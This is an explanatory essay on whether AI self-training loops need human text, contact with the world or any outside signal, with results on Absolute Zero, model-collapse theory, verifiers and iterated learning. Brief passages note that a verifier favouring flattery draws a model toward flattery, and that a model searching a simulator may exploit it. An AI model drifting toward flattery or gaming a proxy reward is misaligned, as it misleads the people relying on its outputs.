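*CompassPlay* reran Absolute Zero's method on the 7-billion-weight coder model with three random seeds. Average accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% on coding tests, with similar results across the three runs, and from 40.5% to 47.7% in mathematics. These gains confirm the direction of the original result but not its size. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, Zhao and colleagues had reported a gain of 18.6 points, but the gain in the rerun was 7.3. On AMC23, a small set of competition questions, they had reported a gain of 17.5 points, but accuracy in the rerun fell by about one point. The two studies' starting scores differ by up to five points, so their test procedures weren't identical. The rerun gives the more cautious estimate because it averages eleven late measurements from each run.

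A single run without proposer training scored 48.0% in mathematics, slightly above the full method. On this evidence, the gain in mathematics came from practising on checked tasks, and rewarding the proposer for difficulty added little.

*CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer when training on a new task would shift the model's weights in the same direction as training on a small set of reference solutions. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, hidden from both the proposer and the solver. Accuracy rose by a further 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. Only the coding gain is larger than the spread between runs, so the mathematics gain may be luck. If the result holds up, a few dozen outside examples can steer a self-training loop in a useful direction without serving as training text.

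Theorem proving is the other main testing ground. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) supplements the proposer and solver with a guide that rates the quality of each proposed theorem, while the Lean compiler checks the proofs. Its stated goal is to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed, hard set, and it reports that long runs can still collapse even though every accepted proof is valid. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems. A model trained with its reward plus a novelty bonus proved as many theorems as one trained with a difficulty reward had after 150 rounds, in 40% less computing time.

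Those theorem-proving results come from one run per method, and they are running totals of every theorem the solver has proved. A running total can't fall, even if the model loses the ability to prove theorems it once proved. It therefore measures how much a loop has found, which is a weaker property than stability.

### Whether human text did the work beforehand

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but none of the language models described here did. Each was trained on an enormous amount of human writing before self-play began, so the "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the training that came afterwards. A defender of human text can reasonably argue that these self-play loops rely on what the models had already learned from that writing.

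The results support part of this objection. Absolute Zero's overall gain grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected mathematics problems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also started from human work. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more.

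A random start works in Go because every game ends with a score, however badly both sides play, so the model can learn from even its first game. Random text almost never runs as a program. The chance that eighteen random keystrokes spell "def f(x): return x", the trivial function that seeded Absolute Zero, is less than one in 10^35. Other short programs would serve as well, but there are far too few of them to make up for such low odds. If the executor returns only errors, the model has nothing to learn from, so it must first be able to write programs that sometimes work. So far, models have gained that ability from human text.

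Earlier training on human text doesn't explain why some self-training loops improve and others decay. The OLMo-2 models that got worse when trained on their own output had also been trained on a great deal of human text first. The Verus experiment used the same starting model and original specifications with and without the verifier, and only the version with the verifier benefited from new problems. Human text seems to be needed to start such a loop, but these experiments give no sign that more of it is needed to continue, at least for the few hundred training steps they cover.

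A subtler version of the objection is that self-play only makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce with luck. Wilf and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because they include how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. An earlier system that only prompts a model with worked examples solved 24.1% of the original problems on the first attempt and 63.4% within ten. Training on verified answers to those problems raised the first-attempt rate to 34.5% but left the ten-attempt rate at 63.4%, as the objection predicts. Adding self-written problems raised the ten-attempt rate to 80.1%. The comparison is loose, because the prompting system saw fifty examples at a time, and a model might solve the same problems without training if it had a thousand attempts. Still, practice on new problems seems to have extended the range of problems the model could solve,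 which training on the original problems alone had not done.

All of these gains are in code and mathematics, and the tests cover only those subjects. The scores would not have changed if a self-trained model had forgotten why the Spanish went to the Americas, as the small model trained on synthetic Wikipedia text did.

### Whether an executor counts as the world

Python, Lean, Verus and the rules of chess are all human inventions. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey that sorts training methods by how much continuing human work they need, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that execution results and accepted proofs may still rest on references, rules or environments that people made. On this view, Absolute Zero has replaced one human product with another.

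People wrote the rules of programming languages, but stability depends on who controls the results. Guido van Rossum designed Python, yet neither he nor the model decides what a new program will print. Once people have built the interpreter, its output can correct the model on any number of programs that nobody has seen before. Human text can't provide unlimited new corrections in this way, because someone has to write down each new fact.

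The objection has more force against what a model can learn from an executor. A program's output already follows from the program and the rules of Python. Running the program usefully reveals a consequence that the model couldn't reliably work out, but it provides no information about tenancy law or side effects. Loops built on formal checkers can therefore make a model better at reasoning within a set of rules, but they can't test whether those rules describe anything outside the computer.

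Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, argues for contact with the world more strongly than most. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a model has to keep correcting its approximations against the world itself.

### Learning from consequences

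Silver and Sutton make the most developed argument for this kind of learning. David Silver led the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero work and is now a cofounder of a company that applies the methods of game-playing AI to superintelligence. The company is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

Developers often train language models by asking experts which of two answers is better. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert decides before anyone has acted on the answer. A model trained this way can't discover a good idea that its judges would fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. If a model suggests a cake recipe, the reward should come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. They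 accept human judgment as a reward, provided it comes after the consequences.

They add a thought experiment to argue against relying on human text for stability. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People moved on by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas. A model tied only to human text would, in their words, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The text would keep the model from drifting away from it, so the model's accuracy as measured against the text might never fall. But the model would also keep any mistakes the writers shared, because the text can't show where it is wrong.

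Silver and Sutton's argument goes well beyond the evidence they cite. The successes they list come mostly from games, simulators, formal proof and other problems with checkable answers. Even the robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube and the system for cooling data centres appear in a list of tasks that developers had represented in a simulator. They concede that these methods did not carry over from simulation to open-ended real-world problems.

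### What changes when the checker is a sensor

A physical loop would have the same steps as Absolute Zero. A robot's model chooses a grip, the arm tries to lift a mug, and a force sensor in the gripper detects whether the mug was lifted. In a laboratory, a model proposes the composition of an alloy, machines cast a bar and pull it until it snaps, and the breaking force becomes the reward. This is self-training only if the measurement changes the model's weights. If a scientist reads the result and asks an unchanged model for another suggestion, the laboratory may find a better alloy, but the model's stability is unaffected.

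Measurements are noisier than the results of running Python code. Suppose one alloy is 2% stronger than another, and each strength test has a random error of about 5%. A single test of each picks the stronger alloy only 61% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the laboratory needs to test each alloy about 34 times. A code executor needs only one run to test a program, or two if someone wants to check that the program behaves consistently.

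Random errors average out if the model learns from all the results, but not if the loop keeps only the best ones, as self-training loops often do. If a laboratory tests a hundred equally strong alloys once each, the highest reading will on average be about 12% above the true strength. A model trained on that reading learns the error, and the next round builds on it. Retesting the winners before training on them solves this problem, though the extra tests add expense. Retesting doesn't help with a sensor that always reads too high, because every repeat has the same error.

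Cost and delay are harder to fix with better engineering. AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A robot that tried to lift a mug once a minute without stopping would need more than nine years to make as many attempts, and it would break some of the mugs. Some results also take much longer than a minute. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a language tutor with its student's exam results and a climate project with measured carbon dioxide. An exam comes months after the lessons, and carbon dioxide levels change for many reasons besides the model's advice, so it is hard to tell which action earned the reward.

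A system that learns in the physical world also can't look ahead the way AlphaGo Zero did, because nobody has the exact rules for a kitchen or a human body. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could try out 1,600 continuations before each move. Without this search, the final version's network dropped from 5,185 to 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Silver and Sutton suggest that the system learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and keep correcting it with new observations. Between corrections, the system practises on its own predictions, so an error in the world model can spread much as errors do in other synthetic data.

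Engineers can save money by replacing an experiment with a calculation. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, the reward for finding a stronger material comes from a materials simulator. This reward is grounded in the sense that the model doesn't decide it. But a model that searches a simulator long enough may find materials that are strong only in the simulator.

Finally, somebody has to choose what to measure. An executor leaves little to choose, since the program's output is the whole answer. A sensor measures one quantity that stands in for what people want, and other things can affect that quantity. The gripper's force sensor, for example, also registers a hand pressed against the table. Resting heart rate partly reflects fitness, but some medicines lower it too. Silver and Sutton propose letting users steer how a system combines such signals, which brings human judgment back into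 deciding what counts as success.

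## The case that any outside information will do

On a third view, a self-training loop needs only information that it did not generate. That information could come from a person, a thermometer, another model or a rule that a developer fixed before training began. On this view, human text and contact with the world both help because they come from outside the loop.

Web Directions, a training site for designers and engineers, quotes a clear version of this claim from a paper by Zenil. His proof of collapse applies to systems whose supply of outside signal shrinks to zero. It does not cover systems with "fixed axioms, externally defined objectives, or invariant verifiers."

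The best-known support comes from a 2026 paper in *Physical Review Letters* by Fariba Jangjoo, Matteo Marsili, Yasser Roudi and a colleague. Foffano explains in *Lost in Retraining* that most groups had retrained AI models and watched what happened, while this team wrote equations for models simple enough to solve. The team proved that one outside data point can be enough to prevent collapse.

### Why a closed loop drifts until it sticks

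The team studied exponential families, a class of models that includes the bell curve, the coin flip and the table of word frequencies. In these models, the probability of an outcome s depends on a few measurable features of it, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, each with its own parameter θ:

f(s | θ) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a coin, the only feature is whether it landed heads, and θ sets how often that happens.

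The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In an exponential family, this makes the model's average for each feature equal the average in the data. If 70 of 100 coin flips are heads, the fitted model gives heads a probability of 70%.

In a closed loop, the next hundred flips come from the fitted coin. They may include 66 heads or 74, but the expected number is 70. The coin's probability of heads is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If 74 heads turn up, the next coin lands heads 74% of the time, and nothing moves it back toward 70% because the loop has no record of the earlier flips.

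The drift ends when a round comes up all heads or all tails, because the next coin can then produce nothing else. The expected share of heads stays at 70%, so the chance of ending at all heads must also be 70%. More generally, suppose a feature starts at an average of φ₀ and the loop can stick only at the feature's minimum, φ₋, or its maximum, φ₊. The loop then ends at the maximum with probability (φ₀ − φ₋)/(φ₊ − φ₋). The same argument explains why, for each word in the frequency table, the chance of being the last one left equaled its starting frequency.

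The team also worked through the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet made of N spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Suppose ten spins don't affect each other and their total averages +2 at the start. The loop then has a (2 + 10)/20, or 60%, chance of ending with every spin up, and otherwise ends with every spin down.

If the spins do affect each other, the loop can get stuck at any of the eleven possible totals. For example, once every sample in a round has exactly six spins up, every later sample will too, although which six can still vary. Variety in the total would then have collapsed completely, even though a measure based on individual spins might look almost normal.

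Something closely similar happens in language models. Training a model on an answer adjusts its weights to make that answer more probable. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if the answers are exact samples from the model, these adjustments cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Self-training then has no built-in tendency to make the model more certain, though chance can still shift the model.

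They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model that repeatedly answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its answers. Under common settings, the entropy of its output, a measure of how spread out its word choices are, fell by 60% over four rounds. Entropy stayed flat when the team trained the model on each answer once instead of twice and stopped excluding the least likely words during sampling. That run used only one random seed, and five rounds are too few to rule out slow drift, but the result suggests that ordinary training choices cause much of the narrowing that people attribute to self-training.

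### One outside observation per round

Now suppose that each round combines M samples from the model with m samples from an outside source, q, that stays fixed. The developer may also use a prior, p₀(θ), which favours some parameter values over others before any data arrives. Let u be 1 if the developer uses a prior and 0 otherwise. For large M, Marsili's team showed that the parameters stop drifting towards a dead end and settle into a distribution proportional to

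p₀(θ)^(2u) × exp(−2m × KL(q‖θ)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's, and is zero when they match exactly. With no prior, the model therefore spends most of its time near the parameters that best match the source, and a larger m keeps it closer to them.

The formula doesn't contain M, so even a million synthetic samples don't cancel the effect of a single outside point. Each round, the outside points pull the model about m/M of the way towards the source, while the variance of the random error in the synthetic samples is proportional to 1/M. Multiplying M by ten makes both ten times smaller, so the balance between them stays the same, but the model takes ten times as many rounds to reach it.

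The team's Poisson example concerns counts, such as the number of calls a helpline receives in an hour. In a closed loop, if every synthetic hour in a round has zero calls, the next model and all later ones predict only zeros. Suppose the true average is four calls, and each round includes one real hour. The model's average then settles around four, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With a hundred real hours per round, the standard deviation falls to 0.14.

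"One data point" here means one new data point in every round. If the developer reused the same real hour each time, the model's average would settle around whatever that hour's count was.

Preventing a dead end also falls far short of keeping the model accurate. The developer would get a standard deviation of 1.4 by averaging just two real hours, yet after a thousand rounds the loop has received a thousand. Storing and averaging them all would give a far better estimate.

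Estimates are worse for rare events. Suppose that calls about one side effect arrive once every ten hours on average, and each round again includes one hour of real data. By the team's formula, the model's estimate is less than a tenth of the true rate about half the time. The estimate can always recover when another call appears in the outside data, so the model hasn't collapsed in the team's sense, but someone relying on it would often conclude that the side effect hardly existed.

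### Priors as anchors

In the formula, a prior can also replace outside data. With u = 1 and m = 0, the settled distribution is proportional to p₀². The prior keeps the model from collapsing, but in the long run the model reflects only the prior, whatever the original data were.

A prior counts as outside information because the developer sets it in advance and the loop can't change it. Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values during training, can serve the same purpose. Le restarted OPT-125m from its original weights each round, and those weights were also outside information of this kind.

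A prior works only if it pushes the model away from the place where it would otherwise stick. In the Poisson example, the team used a prior that favours low averages. Without outside data, the model still could not leave zero once it got there, however weak or strong the prior was, because a preference for low values does not push it back up.

### The gap between the proof and large networks

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but the proof covers only exponential families. According to the announcement, there is similar evidence from Restricted Boltzmann Machines, a simple kind of neural network, but the team has not yet tested larger networks.

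The derivation requires every change in the parameters to change the model's probabilities. Large networks don't meet this condition, because many different settings of their weights produce the same output. The derivation also assumes that training finds the best fit every round, which rarely happens with large networks.

Sampling temperature creates another problem. Marchi and colleagues note that their theorem about biased sampling still holds when a limited amount of external data enters every round. A coin example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a real coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each round combines 100 flips from the model with one real flip. At T = 1, the model's share of heads varies around 60%. At T = 0.5, sampling squares the odds every round, and if we ignore chance, the model settles at 99.6% heads. The real flips keep tails from disappearing completely,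 but they move the model only about 1% of the way back toward 60% each round, which is far too little to offset the effect of the lower temperature.

### How "outside" became "human"

The formula requires only that the outside source stay fixed, so Foffano refers to data "not generated by the same model", and King's College London to a data point "from the outside world". Several news reports presented the result as evidence for human data in particular. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* gives the remedy as "a single human-made data point", and Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* gives it as "one real, human generated data point". Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* first describes the data point as coming from outside the loop, then concludes that models need "a steady trickle of real human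 data".

The reporters' mistake is partly understandable. Roudi gave Live Science the example of a real image that a person had classified correctly, and said such a point would be tied to something "independently verifiable". That example has a human label, a link to the world and an origin outside the loop, but the theorem relies only on the outside origin. A thermometer reading would also work, and so would text from an unrelated model that stayed fixed.

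An inaccurate source would also keep the model stable. If the helpline's records always missed half the calls, the model would settle around half the true number and stay there. The theorem guarantees that the model stays near its source, and whether that is desirable depends on how accurate the source is.

### A verifier pulls the model towards its own beliefs

Outside information can also enter through a filter. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied loops in which a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic item and the next model trains only on the accepted ones. Only the first model trains on real data.

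Their theory again uses linear regression. The verifier has an estimate of the true parameters and a tolerance around it, and it accepts answers close enough to what the estimate predicts. The team assumes that the true parameters lie within the tolerance, though the estimate itself may be off.

Suppose the model's answers scatter around −1 and the verifier's centre is 0.3. Answers below −1 are further from the centre than those above it, so the verifier rejects more of them. The average accepted answer is therefore higher than −1, and the next model starts from that average. Even a lenient filter has a large effect. If the answers follow a bell curve and the model is already near the centre, a filter that rejects only answers more than two standard deviations from the centre discards about one in twenty, but it shrinks the model's remaining distance from the centre by about 23% in one round.

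Yi and colleagues prove that the verifier makes retraining a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the model's distance from the verifier's centre by a factor below one, apart from sampling noise. The noise fades if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Without a verifier, the expected change in the model is zero, which is the martingale result in another setting. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

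To see how this affects accuracy, suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.3 and the model starts at −1. If there is no noise and the model's distance from the centre is multiplied by 0.8 each round, its value after k rounds is 0.3 − 1.3 × 0.8^k.

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| 6 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
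| 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The error almost vanishes around round 7, because the model passes the truth on its way to the verifier's centre. After that, every round makes the model worse, and its error approaches 0.3. A developer who judged progress by the verifier's acceptance rate would see improvement throughout. To know when to stop, the developer would need a second source of information that is closer to the truth than the verifier. The final model is still much better than the first in this example, but a model that started at −0.2 would end up worse than it began.

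A verifier can pass on preferences as well as factual beliefs. A judge that rated flattering answers slightly higher would draw a model towards flattery in the same way.

A perfectly centred verifier can also be ineffective. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) note that Yi and colleagues' design reduces regression to estimating separate averages. They analysed a more general version, in which the verifier measures the error of each answer exactly and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold. Over repeated rounds, the model's initial error shrinks quickly only if the threshold is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers.

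A verifier can only choose among the answers it receives. If a model always answers exactly −1, the verifier has no better answer to accept. If the answers vary enough and training updates the whole model, halving the verifier's already strict threshold makes the inherited squared error about sixteen times smaller. But fewer answers pass, so the developer has to generate more.

A verifier with too little information from outside the loop can leave a model worse off than no verifier at all. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider verifiers that are each based on only a small, unrepresentative slice of the data, as might happen among hospitals that can't share records. Selection then becomes biased and can cause the collapse it was supposed to prevent. For instance, a verifier based only on adult patients may reject accurate synthetic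 records of children as unrealistic.

### Filters built from human work

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then ran 40 rounds of retraining. In each round, the generator produced new images, a verifier scored how real each one looked, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. Without a verifier, quality deteriorated badly.

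The best self-trained generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and quality declined with the weakest. The theory predicts this if the information in the verifier limits what the generator can learn. Yi and colleagues also suspect that the verifier rejected too many hard-to-draw digits, which would have reduced variety.

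Their other experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. Each round, the model wrote summaries for the training articles, and a program scored them by how many words they shared with the reference summaries. The next model trained on only the best-scoring 12.5%. Over fifteen rounds, scores on separate test articles rose and then levelled off. Without this filter, scores fluctuated around the starting level, so the filter improved a process that wasn't visibly collapsing without it.

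Both experiments show that outside information can guide a model without appearing in its training data. They are weaker evidence that the kind of information doesn't matter, because both verifiers depended on human work. One had learned from 60,000 samples of people's handwriting, and the other compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. A defender of human text could fairly say that human data was still guiding the models, though it was used to judge their output instead of as text to imitate.

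### A model's own confidence as the filter

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that a model can keep itself stable by checking its own work, which would contradict the claim that a loop needs outside information. The model keeps or discards its outputs according to its own confidence, with no external check. According to the paper, this filter alone can keep errors bounded even when all the training data is synthetic, whereas without the filter or enough real data, errors grow exponentially. An earlier 2025 paper by much of the same group, *A Theoretical Perspective*, had relied on a constant proportion of real data to ensure convergence.

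The guarantee depends on an assumption that links confidence to correctness, as any proof of this kind must. If a model gives the right answer to a question seven times in ten, then answering eleven times and keeping the majority answer will make it right about 92% of the time, and training on that answer makes it more reliable. But if the model gives the same wrong answer seven times in ten, the same procedure selects that wrong answer about 92% of the time. The calculation is identical in both cases, so the procedure can't be used to distinguish them.

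The link between confidence and correctness usually comes from the real data that trained the first model, which is one way outside information can enter unnoticed. A developer might also calculate confidence with a saved copy of an earlier model, choose the confidence threshold using questions with known answers, or supply a fixed set of human-written questions every round. Each of these adds something the current model could not have produced for itself. If none of them happens after the first round, the filter can still preserve what the model has learned or help it use that knowledge more consistently, but it can't add information about events after the training data ended.

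The third view has to allow for this kind of improvement. AlphaGo Zero needed no facts beyond the rules of Go, and a language model can likewise improve by working out the consequences of what it already knows, if it reasons correctly more often than it repeats its mistakes. Counting outside information is therefore a poor way to predict how far a loop can improve, though it does show which facts the loop cannot learn.

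Sumit and colleagues measured how far a real model's confidence can be trusted. Before self-training, their Qwen model answered 57% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, but its average confidence was 96%. Its confidence still gave some indication of which answers were correct. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score.

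Five rounds of ordinary self-training barely changed the model's overall accuracy, but they made its most confident answers, which a confidence filter would rely on, less accurate. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 87% to 80%. When the team trained only on the more confident half of the answers each round, the model became even more overconfident. They ran that version with only one random seed. It measured overconfidence rather than collapse, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the theorem's link between confidence and correctness may weaken as self-training continues.

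## Does the author matter once the content is controlled?

A model in training receives only a sequence of tokens. If a nurse and a chatbot wrote exactly the same page, both copies would change the weights in the same way. Authorship can therefore affect a self-training loop only through differences in the text, such as its facts, its error rate, how much its pages vary, and its style. Most of the experiments described so far changed all of these together. Several others hold some of them fixed, but none changes only the author.

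### Human text that does harm

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, compared the effects of training on different kinds of human-written text. They drew two training sets from a million public posts made on Twitter (now X) from 2021 to 2023. "Junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and reposts. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or reposts. The team continued training four small open models on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then gave them a little instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and answers.

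The junk did far more damage than the control posts. Meta's Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77.2% of a set of hard school science questions before this training, 72.1% after training on the control posts, and 57.2% after training on the junk. On tests of finding information in long texts, its score fell from 93.9 to 89.7 with the control posts and to 71.0 with the junk. The junk-trained model gave 84% of its wrong answers on the science questions without reasoning first.

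Models trained on junk posts selected only by popularity scored 16.6 points below control on the science questions, compared with 10.0 points below when the junk was selected only by length, so short posts alone don't explain the drop. The team also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort posts by whether they were shallow or attention-seeking. Training on the junk from that sort lowered scores by about nine points, but the loss disappeared when better posts made up 20% of the mix.

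The damage from the short, popular posts was hard to repair. After instruction tuning on nearly five times as many tokens as the posts contained, the model still scored 17.3 points below its original result on the science questions. Training on a smaller amount of ordinary web text helped less.

A filter for human authorship would have let through almost all of these posts. Even the control posts lowered the scores, so being fresh and human isn't enough to make text protective. But the experiment had no machine-written arm and no self-training loop, so it doesn't indicate whether human junk is better or worse than a model's own output.

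### Closed chains of people

People can form a closed loop too. In what psychologists call iterated learning, one person learns from some examples and produces new ones, and the next person learns only from those. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied chains of Bayesian learners, who start with a prior and update it by the rules of probability. They proved that such a chain eventually reflects only the learners' shared prior and nothing of what the first person taught. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) illustrates this with Quenya, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. Even if the first person teaches Quenya, learners who all expect English eventually teach each other English.

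An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every learner starts out 80% sure that people follow rule A and 20% sure that they follow rule B. Someone following A says "a" nine times in ten and "b" otherwise, and someone following B does the reverse. Each learner hears one word, works out how probable each rule now is, adopts a rule with that probability and says one word to the next learner. If the first speaker follows B, the next learner adopts A with a probability of 37%. By the fifth learner the probability is 77%, and it settles at 80%, as it also would if the first speaker followed A. It stays there because, when 80% of learners follow A, each word is as common as the next learners expect, so their beliefs don't change on average.

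*Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) notes that the result depends on assumptions, including that the learners share a prior. Even so, real people behave much as the result predicts. In one experiment on learning mathematical functions, chains of people settled on rising straight lines within four generations, whatever function the first person had seen. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which people passed on a miniature artificial language. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

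These chains contain only human output, and they still lose the original information. They don't degenerate into gibberish, because each new person brings expectations formed outside the chain. Le's restarted OPT-125m was similar in this respect. The people in these experiments could see only the last person's answers, with no further look at the thing they were supposed to describe, whereas Darwin's readers could go and look at a pigeon. The chains are therefore evidence that human authorship is not a sufficient safeguard, and they are consistent with either of the other two views.

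Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a comparable chain with two language models. In each of ten generations, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous generation's text. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With Llama-2-7B, a chain that started from ordinary text scored 0.41 at first, and one that started from sentences a program had generated from a perfectly regular grammar scored 0.52. The chains ended at 0.31 and 0.33, so the origin of the starting text made little difference on this measure.

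Keeping a random 70% of each generation's text made no difference, but keeping the 70% that a larger language model rated clearest and most coherent held the score at 0.48. That filter used no human judge and no measurement of the world, although the larger model had learned from human text.

### Checked machine answers against human ones

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of human and model authors in *Escaping Collapse*. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on about 7,000 school mathematics problems and, separately, on 374 Python exercises. One version learned from human-written solutions, while the others spent five rounds learning from model-written solutions to the same problems. The table shows the percentage of unseen test problems that each version solved.

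| Training solutions | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| The model's own, unchecked | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| The model's own, correct ones only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus extra answers to problems it failed | 44.6 | 32.8 |

In mathematics, the model's own correct solutions were as useful as the human ones, and adding extra answers gave a clear lead. The extra answers were also generated by a model. To simulate an outside helper, the team had the original Gemma model make many more attempts at the hard problems. It supplied its correct answers where it had any and a wrong one where it had none.

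The dataset has one human solution per problem, while the model could contribute several correct ones, which put the human solutions at a disadvantage unrelated to their authorship. In Python, the version trained on human solutions solved 92.5% of its training exercises but only 25.8% of new ones, so it had largely memorised a very small set. People also wrote all the problems and the answer key used to check the mathematics. The results show that people do not need to write out the working, provided something outside the loop can check the answer.

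Amin and colleagues also proved that such a loop can approach perfect accuracy even when most of the outside answers are wrong. The loop needs some fixed share of those answers to be right and a way to identify which of the model's own answers are right. If one outside answer in ten is right and the outside answers carry little weight in training, 58 rounds are enough to reach 95% accuracy on 7,000 problems, with about 170 attempts at each problem per round. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, but it assumes nothing about who or what supplies the outside answers.

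In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues used a dataset of 307,000 news articles, each with a summary written by a professional. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of the dataset, had it summarise every article, and kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these machine summaries, about 38,000 in all, scored higher than one trained on all 307,000 human summaries.

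Sheen and Zhou cite both studies as evidence that checked synthetic data can outperform a full human-written dataset. In the summary study, however, the selection process used all 307,000 human versions, so the winning model had indirectly used the full human dataset. The final test also measured word overlap with human summaries, which the selection had favoured. As with Yi and colleagues' summaries, human text still influenced the model, though it may be more useful for selecting synthetic text than as text to copy.

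In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, no human wrote any of the data. A computer generated random matrices and calculated their eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and a small network learned to predict them. A new network trained on ten million of the first network's unchecked predictions did worse than the first. When the team kept only predictions within 1% of the true values, accuracy nearly doubled. At least one of the first network's fifty leading candidates for each matrix was right 60.4% of the time, but its top-ranked candidate was right only 19.2% of the time.

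For questions with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues derived the point at which checking starts to work. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, and suppose the verifier accepts a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. The new model learns the true rule if

(1 − p)φ > pψ,

which means that right answers outnumber wrong ones among those accepted. Suppose 60 answers in 100 are wrong and the verifier accepts every right answer. If it also accepts half of the wrong ones, 40 right answers face 30 wrong ones, and training succeeds. If it accepts three quarters of them, 45 wrong answers outnumber the 40 right ones, and the model learns the opposite of the truth. Authorship can enter this condition only by changing one of the three rates.

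### Rewritten pages and their human sources

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge, needs far more varied text than answers to set questions. Developers have been replacing human wording on a large scale at this stage. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* used the same unfiltered web crawl as its natural text and as the source for its synthetic text. A 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral produced the synthetic text, which consisted of rewritten pages and textbooks. This design changes the wording while keeping the origin of the facts roughly constant.

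Rewriting can also change the content. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web pages as Wikipedia-style articles, which were on average 43% shorter than typical pages in the source collection. Some of the missing text was probably padding, but some may have been the obscure details that self-training loops lose first. The training mix also included the original pages, so the rewrites did not have to preserve everything.

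Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tested whether adding new machine-written documents improves a model more than repeating the human-written ones. They trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then used its output alongside the originals to train a 3-billion-weight model on up to a trillion tokens. With the same amount of computing, this worked better than repeating the originals and gave a good part, but not all, of the improvement available from twenty times as much distinct real text. Developers who run out of human text may therefore do better to generate variations on it than to repeat it, but they should still prefer new human text if they can get it.

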